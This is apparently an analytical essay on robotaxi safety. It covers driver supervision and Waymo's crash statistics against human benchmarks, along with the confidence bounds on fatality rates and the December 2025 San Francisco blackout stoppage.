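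*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* links skill loss to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic after the automation handed them control. But the passage it quotes from the accident report blames the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude. That is evidence that the pilots never learned the skill, and little evidence that they lost it. New drivers could have the same problem, because someone who learns in a largely automated car may never master driving, whereas the 747 pilots had mastered hand-flying before they came to rely on automation.

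It is less clear whether experienced drivers or control-room staff lose skills in the same way. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a simulated air traffic control task in which people must catch aircraft conflicts that the automation has missed. This design can measure how attention varies within a session, but not how years of reliance affect skill. If drivers follow the same pattern as the pilots, they would still steer well but get worse at anticipating trouble or understanding an unusual junction.

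### What disappears with the supervisor

A robotaxi has no driver to get bored or react late, but also none to step in when the automation fails. On the test track, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object that the automation would have hit.

An invented example shows how much a driver's rescues can add to safety. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 100 hours and its driver succeeds 95% of the time, which leaves one unrescued failure every 2,000 hours. Engineers then improve the software tenfold, so the car needs rescuing only once every 1,000 hours. The driver now pays less attention and catches only 60% of failures, which leaves one unrescued failure every 2,500 hours, an interval only 25% longer than before. If the company then removes the driver, the interval falls to 1,000 hours, and the software must improve another 2.5 times to make up for it.

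How much a human supervisor improves safety depends on which of the software's failures the person catches. Eckhardt and Lee's result about pairs of programs applies here too, because a supervisor adds less protection if the situations in which the software fails are also hard for people. In thick fog, both may miss the same pedestrian. But one of the driving models failed at simulated roadworks because the cones had been removed, and few human drivers would fail for that reason. A supervisor can also cause harm, for instance by braking or swerving when the car was responding correctly.

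People also improvise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay that builds on Bainbridge, argues that engineers in her field usually treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their own solutions would work without it. A driver who sees that a procedure does not fit the situation can do something else. Remote assistance restores some of that ability, but only when the software sends a request for help.

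### Better supervision, or safety without it

Nkusi and colleagues want cars to announce possible limits even at the risk of being overcautious, and eye monitors to respond to changes in a driver's glances over the whole drive. Their results give this some support. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. The Munich results complicate that warning, since drivers with less trust reacted sooner. However, announced limits differ from failures, and a car that asked for help too often would produce the false alarms that make people ignore warnings.

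Interfaces can also help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched automated ground and air vehicles for hazards. They rated their own awareness higher with touch cues, with or without visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and the touch cues did not add to their workload. These self-ratings do not prove that they would catch more hazards.

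The evidence for training is mixed. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of navigation and fault diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators. Yet pilots who said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instruments did no better in the failure tests than the other pilots. Their practice may have covered only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice at work.

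The main argument for systems that are safe without timely human help is that some failures develop too quickly for people to respond. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The test-track crashes support her argument, since reminders and instructions did not prevent them. Colley and colleagues cite research that found it unsafe to require a remote driver to take control within seconds at high speed. Taking over is more reasonable once the car has stopped at the roadside or is moving at less than 10 mph.

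On this evidence, a car should not depend on a person for anything that has to happen within about five seconds. When a minute or two is available, good interfaces and enough staff can help considerably. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A car can stop more easily than an aircraft, but someone may still have to get the car moving again.

### Simulators and real driving

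The Munich experiment may have produced more or less complacency than real driving would. Its drivers had only five sessions to get used to the system, while owners have years. Drivers who had not encountered the system's limits seemed to look away for shorter periods on the last drive, perhaps because they expected something unusual at the end of a study. On the other hand, nobody could get hurt, and the researchers supplied a tablet with videos and a quiz and asked people to make themselves comfortable. Most participants were young men. Such a study is therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for predicting how many drivers will crash.

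The remote assistance experiment has similar limits. Its participants were novices, and trained staff would probably do better. But Colley and colleagues did not simulate network delay, and sessions of about 80 minutes cannot reproduce the tedium of a full shift. Casner's tests were closer to real work because they put professional pilots in a full simulator of the aircraft they flew.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They studied 6,206 of these in detail, excluding those where the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off. Many real takeovers therefore start after the driver has noticed something, whereas a typical simulator study starts with an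 alarm.

Danger could continue after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it was lowest in the five seconds after the switch rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the minimum came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. An experiment that stops measuring when the driver touches the brake would miss this period. The recordings do not show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. Because Wang and Zhou selected moments when it switched off, they also cannot tell how often drivers failed to notice a danger at all.

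## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

A robotaxi has no supervisor in the car, so its crash record reflects the combined performance of its learned model, the hand-written checks around it and its remote staff. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities.

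### Waymo's results

Waymo publishes enough detail to estimate how many crashes its percentages are based on. The intervals in the table are approximate. They assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, and that the figures for human drivers are exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
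| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

These intervals account only for chance. With 183 injury crashes, chance has little effect, and an error in the figure for human drivers could matter much more. Chance can have a large effect on results for single cities. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

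The reduction in injury crashes has changed little as Waymo's mileage has grown. It was 80% in Waymo's first study of this kind, which covered 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types, of which collisions between vehicles at junctions showed the largest reduction. Waymo then reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave the same figure at 220 million.

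Over the same period, the reduction in serious-injury crashes rose to 95%, from 91% at 96 million miles (a figure relayed by EVMagz). The latest rise comes from a quarter in which Waymo added about 50 million miles and apparently no serious-injury crashes, since the published figures imply a total of three by both March and June. The 95% may be too high, as Waymo could still add a crash or two to recent months. It counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks the others as unknown.

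### Matching the cars with human drivers

Federal rules long required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact that caused damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police about such bumps, so a comparison of all crashes would make robotaxis look far worse than they are. Crashes that cause injuries or open airbags are easier to compare with human drivers' crashes. But they are rarer, so detecting a difference in their rate takes more miles than it does for minor crashes, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains. Waymo (2025) changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes, though it still offers rates for minor crashes as downloads.

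Comparisons can also mislead when they mix crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it will look twice as dangerous if that rate is compared with the human rate per crash. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers.

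Waymo calculates its human benchmark from state crash and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, for an average of 2.8. If robotaxis split their miles evenly between the two areas, the fair benchmark is 4. The adjustment is reasonable, but in this hypothetical example it raises the human rate by over 40%.

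Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for injury crashes that are never reported to police, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons less favorable to its own cars.

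The human benchmark also varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Even if every city had Phoenix's benchmark, Waymo's overall rate would be 66% lower than the benchmark. These choices heavily affect the exact percentage, but not the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes.

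### Checks from outside the company

The best independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 22% met that standard. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 64 of the crashes that did to Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

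The researchers had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and another team might have judged some of the crashes differently. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate, while the company's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what people report to the police may explain the weak result. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The method probably understates Waymo's advantage, though, because it counts every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, while human drivers often don't report crashes in order to protect their insurance premiums.

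Teoh and colleagues also tested whether robotaxis cause collisions by braking unexpectedly. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. If unexpected braking were a serious problem, Waymo's cars should have been hit from behind more often than human drivers were. Still, Waymo's software has the least control over crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless crashes with an injury or an opened airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

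Liability insurance claims differ from crash counts because they include only incidents in which someone alleges that the insured party owes them money. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. These results agree with the crash data, but they are not a fully independent check because Waymo took part in the study.

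### Empty cars, old cars and good weather

Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles carried no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. This reply is convincing because airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

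Empty miles matter more for another reason. If half of Waymo's miles carry nobody, its rate per mile of useful travel doubles to about 1.34 injury crashes per million. That is 64% below the human rate, which is still a large reduction. (Human taxis drive empty too, so the comparison is harsh on Waymo unless its riders would otherwise have driven themselves.)

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study tested part of this objection by comparing Waymo only with human drivers of the newest cars, and the reductions barely changed, to 86% and 90%. Waymo adds that emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which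 make up about a quarter of the total. That would prevent around 12% of all crashes, far too few to explain an 82% reduction.

The average driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep. Waymo says it chose this standard to measure its effect on the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also says that no public data support a comparison with taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover made a narrower comparison in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), using state data on Uber trips in San Francisco. They found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers.

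Waymo's figures come from five cities that don't get much snow, and they exclude freeways, so they cannot show how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter or at 65 mph. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two newer studies that examine time and location.

### How many miles without a death?

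Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

If a fleet's death rate is *p* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. A fleet with a death rate above 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5% chance of such a record, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the rate. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this kind of calculation famous in a study of self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation.

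Even a much safer fleet would probably fail that test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. With one death, it would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same claim, and with two, about 525 million.

The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles, in San Francisco and Arizona, that fall within the 271 million miles, and a later one in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Two fatal crashes over that distance give an upper limit on the fatal crash rate of about 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national death rate, so Waymo is right not to claim a reduction in deaths yet. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes rural highways and counts deaths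 instead of vehicles in fatal crashes.

The same rule is more informative for events that happen more often. In Los Angeles, Waymo drove 67.1 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which gives an upper limit of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.15.

"95% confidence" here does not mean a 95% probability that the fleet is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress this difference and offer a method that does give such a probability. It starts with how sure an assessor was before road testing, then assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. Suppose the assessor was 80% sure that a car met a target of 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. In the least favourable case, the car either only just meets the target or is very slightly worse than human drivers. The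 assessor would then need about 144 million death-free miles to be 95% sure that the car was no worse than human drivers. But the initial 80% is hard to justify for a learned model whose design nobody can prove correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simpler safety systems around the model could help justify it.

### When miles are not separate tests

The calculation assumes that the car and its driving conditions stay the same, but Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company replies that most of the miles are recent and that smaller portions would be too uncertain to interpret. That is a fair defence of averaging past results, but a new version could behave differently. If it had driven 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone would give an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, 25 times the human rate. Zhao and colleagues show how earlier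 miles can still count as evidence if there are good reasons to think the new version is no worse. Those reasons would have to come mostly from tests before release.

Failures may also cluster. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) point out that a sudden change in conditions could cause an automated vehicle to make several mistakes in a row. Their model lets the chance of failure depend on whether the previous trial failed. An assessor who wrongly assumes that trials are independent can become too confident. In some scenarios, a record with no failures even justifies less confidence than one with a few, probably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster.

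Fleet mileage is weakest as evidence about dangers that arise only on unusual days. Ten thousand cars collect miles much faster than a hundred, but they don't collect days any faster. If a city goes 365 days without a mass stoppage, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/365 a day, or about three stoppages a year. Adding cars would not lower that limit. A fleet could therefore drive a billion safe miles and still have a serious risk of a fleet-wide failure every year or two.

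### What other companies' data allow

IIHS says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for its American competitors. Zoox had 18 crashes in California in the first nine months or so of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that count can't be converted to a rate without the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. If junction crashes are a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human crashes, the cars are relatively better at junctions, but they could still be worse than human drivers in every situation, including at junctions.

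The 10 million autonomous miles Tesla claims are too few to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Even if all of those miles were driverless and nobody was seriously hurt, the upper limit on the rate of serious-injury crashes would be 0.3 per million miles, which is above Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. Baidu's cars have driven much farther without a driver, but the American reporting system doesn't cover their crashes in China. Waymo's results can't be applied to either company because their sensors and software differ from Waymo's.

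### More crashes at a lower rate

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The number of crashes can rise while the rate falls if the cars drive enough additional miles.

In this invented example, a fleet triples its mileage each year while its injury crash rate falls by a quarter.

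| Year | Miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes | Human drivers, at 4 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 0.80 | 8 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 million | 0.60 | 18 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 million | 0.45 | 41 | 360 |

As a robotaxi fleet grows, residents could see five times as many crashes in its third year as in its first, even if the cars have become safer. Growth on this scale is realistic. According to EVMagz, Waymo had driven 16.5 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2025. It drove about 50 million more there in the following year. If Waymo expands from 4,000 cars to 20,000 and each car drives as much as now, its injury crash rate would have to fall by 80% to keep the number of injury crashes level.

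A 2025 change to the federal rules excused companies from reporting many minor incidents. This would lower the rate even if nothing changed on the road, so the fall from 57 to six does not mean that the cars became ten times safer. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was about 0.6 per million miles up to October 2023, close to the present 0.67. The early figure is based on only about four crashes, but if the rate had since fallen tenfold, there would have been nearly 50 in that period.

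### Harm that crash rates leave out

Crash statistics don't record the delay when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching it, and they also leave out near misses. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes videos of Waymo's cars narrowly avoiding a pedestrian and a cyclist, but the company chose those clips, so they can't show how often its cars create a near miss. Infobae reports Koopman's warning that crash-data dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

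The comparison also leaves out some crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's figures exclude freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. Excluding no-contact crashes matches police data on human drivers, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it leaves out a kind of harm that a car prone to stopping in odd places may cause more often than human drivers do.

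### The cost of delay

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, restricting them also leads to injuries. Waymo estimated in its 170-million-mile update that its cars, driving four million miles a week, were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. The latest crash rates imply about 645 fewer injury crashes of all kinds a year if every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one, or about 250 fewer if half the robotaxi miles are empty and replace no human driving.

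Delaying a fleet of that size by a month would therefore result in 20 to 55 additional injury crashes, provided that the cars would have performed as well in their new areas as they have in the five cities. The delay is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes. This is plausible when engineers need the month to repair a dangerous defect in every car, but much less plausible when a city is waiting for the cars to drive enough miles to establish their death rate.

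## Reports of whole fleets stopping at once

Incident reports are the main evidence of the blockages and delays that crash statistics leave out, and the fullest ones concern the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) filed its account in January with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gave the city's account two weeks later, on behalf of its transport, fire, police and emergency departments. Both sides had something to gain, since the city was asking for compulsory disaster planning and more public data, while Waymo was arguing that the commission's new rules did not need to deal with the event.

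### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation left about 130,000 homes and businesses without power. According to the utility's timeline in Smart Cities Dive (2025), the outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later. Waymo's public announcement that it had suspended rides, timed by Mission Local (2025), came over an hour after Waymo says it suspended them.

| Time | Event | Source |
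|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because some of its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
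| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later one of them is still on hold | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city reach their peak | SFMTA |
| Shortly after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension | Mission Local |

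Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The city's records only partly support this. More than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, firefighters at the substation had to move the Waymo to make room for the crews behind them, though that car may have stopped for some other reason.

### What the counts measure

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power, and they had 1,593 stoppages, nearly two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, both counted each stoppage as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were in the area.

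Waymo adds that some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals, because a car stuck in a traffic jam can also meet the definition. For the same reason, it is hard to establish whether robotaxis caused the congestion around San Francisco's Presidio park on the 4 July 2026 public holiday. A car waiting in a jam looks much like a car causing one, and only the time and place of each stop could distinguish them. The stops during the blackout add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars, or 266 hours if they averaged ten minutes. Waymo has not published their lengths, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

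More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. Few cars therefore had to be retrieved, but a car that blocked a lane for 40 minutes and then left would still count among the 96%. That leaves about 64 stoppages. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents. Some of the cars that Waymo retrieved had already parked out of the way.

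Waymo's other figure, more than 7,000 dark signals crossed, has a similar gap because it includes crossings made after a long wait. But even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, only about 23% of the crossings would have involved a stoppage, and the true share must be lower. The cars crossed most of the dark signals without a long delay, so the driving software could evidently handle them.

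SFMTA found 42 reports of trouble with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one vehicle, and seven involved Waymos blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is far too low because bus drivers and dispatchers had more urgent work than filing reports. It also acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the harm done by stalled cars from that done by the blackout, and that the large majority of that day's 3,978 emergency calls were unrelated to automated vehicles.

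Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Could the remote assistants have coped?

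Waymo blames the backlog of confirmation requests, but the published numbers do not obviously support this. The 1,593 stoppages over eleven hours average about 145 an hour. Two months later, Waymo put the number of assistants at 70. If each request took two minutes, that many assistants could answer 2,100 an hour, more than fourteen times the average number of stoppages.

Two minutes per request may be too high an estimate. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). At 20 seconds each, 70 assistants could answer 12,600 requests an hour. Each of the 829 cars would have had to ask for help about 15 times an hour to keep them all busy.

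The surge explains part of the discrepancy. Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 pm, so the daily average understates the peak load. But even if all 1,593 stoppages had occurred in the three hours after 5 pm, there would have been only 531 an hour, a quarter of what the staff could handle if each took two minutes.

The number of stoppages is also a poor guide to the number of requests, because a request answered within two minutes doesn't count as a stoppage. Nobody outside the company knows how many requests there were. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. If 5,000 of the 7,000 crossings took place in the two hours after 5 pm and each needed one confirmation, the cars would have made 2,500 requests an hour, more than the 2,100 that 70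 assistants could answer at two minutes each. Waymo says its cars only sometimes ask, so dark signals are unlikely to have produced more requests than this unless cars asked repeatedly at the same junction.

Probably fewer than 70 people were available to answer them. That figure includes a special team that handles emergency services and collisions, which must have been busy that evening. The other assistants also serve every other city where Waymo operates. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in December, according to Cyprus Mail (2025), so about two-thirds of the fleet was outside the blackout area. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that the company can bring in more assistants as demand rises. His colleague Sam Cooper could not say how many extra staff Waymo had since hired for surges.

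These factors make each other worse. Suppose all 829 cars are on the road at once and each requests help after every 30 minutes of driving. If 35 assistants are free and each request takes three minutes, they can answer 11.7 requests a minute. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 350 cars are still driving, since together they make 11.7 requests a minute. The other 479 are stationary, and each waits about 41 minutes. The table shows how quickly a manageable situation can become this one.

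| Assistants free for San Francisco | Minutes per request | Requests answered an hour | Cars stopped at any moment | Minutes each car is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 | 1,550 | 52 | 2 |
| 70 | 3 | 1,400 | 129 | 5.5 |
| 35 | 2 | 1,050 | 304 | 17 |
| 35 | 3 | 700 | 479 | 41 |

The assumptions are invented, and not all 829 cars were out at the same time. But under the assumptions in the bottom row, there would be 1,593 stoppages in a little over two hours, about as long as the worst of the trouble lasted. Waymo's explanation is plausible only if its assistants were much slower or far fewer that evening than its public descriptions suggest.

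### Lost connections and badly ordered queues

The staff could also have been idle while the cars waited, if the cars' requests were not reaching them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts suspected the blackout had interrupted the mobile service linking the cars to Waymo's remote centres. They said this before Waymo had given its own explanation, and neither of Waymo's later accounts mentions a lost connection. The car drove on after 96% of the stoppages, but that does not show whether the connection failed, because a connection that dropped and came back would give the same result. Waymo could easily check by comparing when each car sent a request with when the request arrived.

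The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers two further possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labels both as speculation. The assistants may have given answers that the cars then rejected. Or Waymo may have managed the queue badly, since pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. One resident told Fortune that he saw five of them crowding the junction outside his apartment. If five cars stand in one lane and an assistant answers one of them every five minutes in random order, the front car waits 15 minutes on average, and the cars behind it can't use their answers until it moves. If the assistants start with the front car, the lane begins to clear after five minutes. Software that treats each car as a separate case would not give the front car priority.

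Smith also asks whether a car that waits in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Under the industry's standard classification, a Level 4 vehicle must reach such a condition without relying on a person. Smith argues that a vehicle that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not may belong in Level 3, which relies on a person. The label matters less than whether the car can get out of the way before it asks for help.

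### Bad management, thin backup or too many questions

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. A good deal of evidence supports this view. The hotline had already failed in June. Waymo has since created an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which suggests that it had no such alert in December. The city also messaged Waymo at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to keep its cars away from the fire on Grant Avenue, but at 5:43 one of its cars was blocking the street.

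However, suspending rides at 5 pm instead of 5:55 might not have helped much. Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A suspension prevents new trips, but cars already on the street still have to cross the same dark junctions to get back to a depot. It would have been better to withdraw them around 3 pm, when the outage was at its peak and the cars were still getting through. But a taxi service that shuts down in every power cut is not much use to people who have lost their other transport. The resident who saw the five Waymos was trying to get to the airport in an Uber because the blackout had closed his train station.

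Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure that a backup exists for catastrophic failures. In the invented example, doubling the number of remote assistants free to respond from 35 to 70 cuts the number of stopped cars from 479 to 129, even when each request takes three minutes. But the extra assistants would have to be trained and available within minutes, and they could not help if the cars were unable to contact them.

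William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, thinks they rely too much on human confirmation and connectivity. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, told Axios that remote help may matter more to safe operation than outsiders realise. The invented example supports them too. If 35 assistants take three minutes over each request but each car asks once an hour instead of once every half hour, the number of stopped cars again falls from 479 to 129, just as it does when the staff is doubled. Asking less often also still helps when the network is down. But, as with raising any warning threshold, the car would sometimes proceed when it should have asked.

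Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter that its remote operators can, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, so that nobody has to wait for a first responder or a recovery crew. This could clear a junction quickly, but each car needs an operator's full attention and a good connection throughout.

These readings are compatible because each identifies a different weakness in the process. Koopman's has the most support in the public record, which shows late decisions and an unreliable hotline but does not show how many assistants were working or how many requests they received. Waymo's remedies address all three. The company says that it has improved its staffing for major incidents and that it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. That marking may not reach the cars, however, because it presumably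 travels over a mobile network, which a blackout can disrupt.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Much less is known about the largest reported robotaxi stoppage in China. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) summarises the official account, a short police notice. From 8:57 pm, a number of Baidu's Apollo Go cars suddenly stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. The police reported no injuries and gave a system malfunction as the preliminary cause. Reuters (2026) noted that the investigation was continuing.

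The notice gives no number of cars, and press reports conflict. TechNode and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* report dozens. Reuters cites a traffic officer who said in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that at least 100 were affected. Internet Info Agency (2026) has "up to 100", which turns the officer's minimum into a maximum. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) repeats social media claims of hundreds. The officer's figure, though only a remark in a video, is the best available because his police force dealt with the stoppage.

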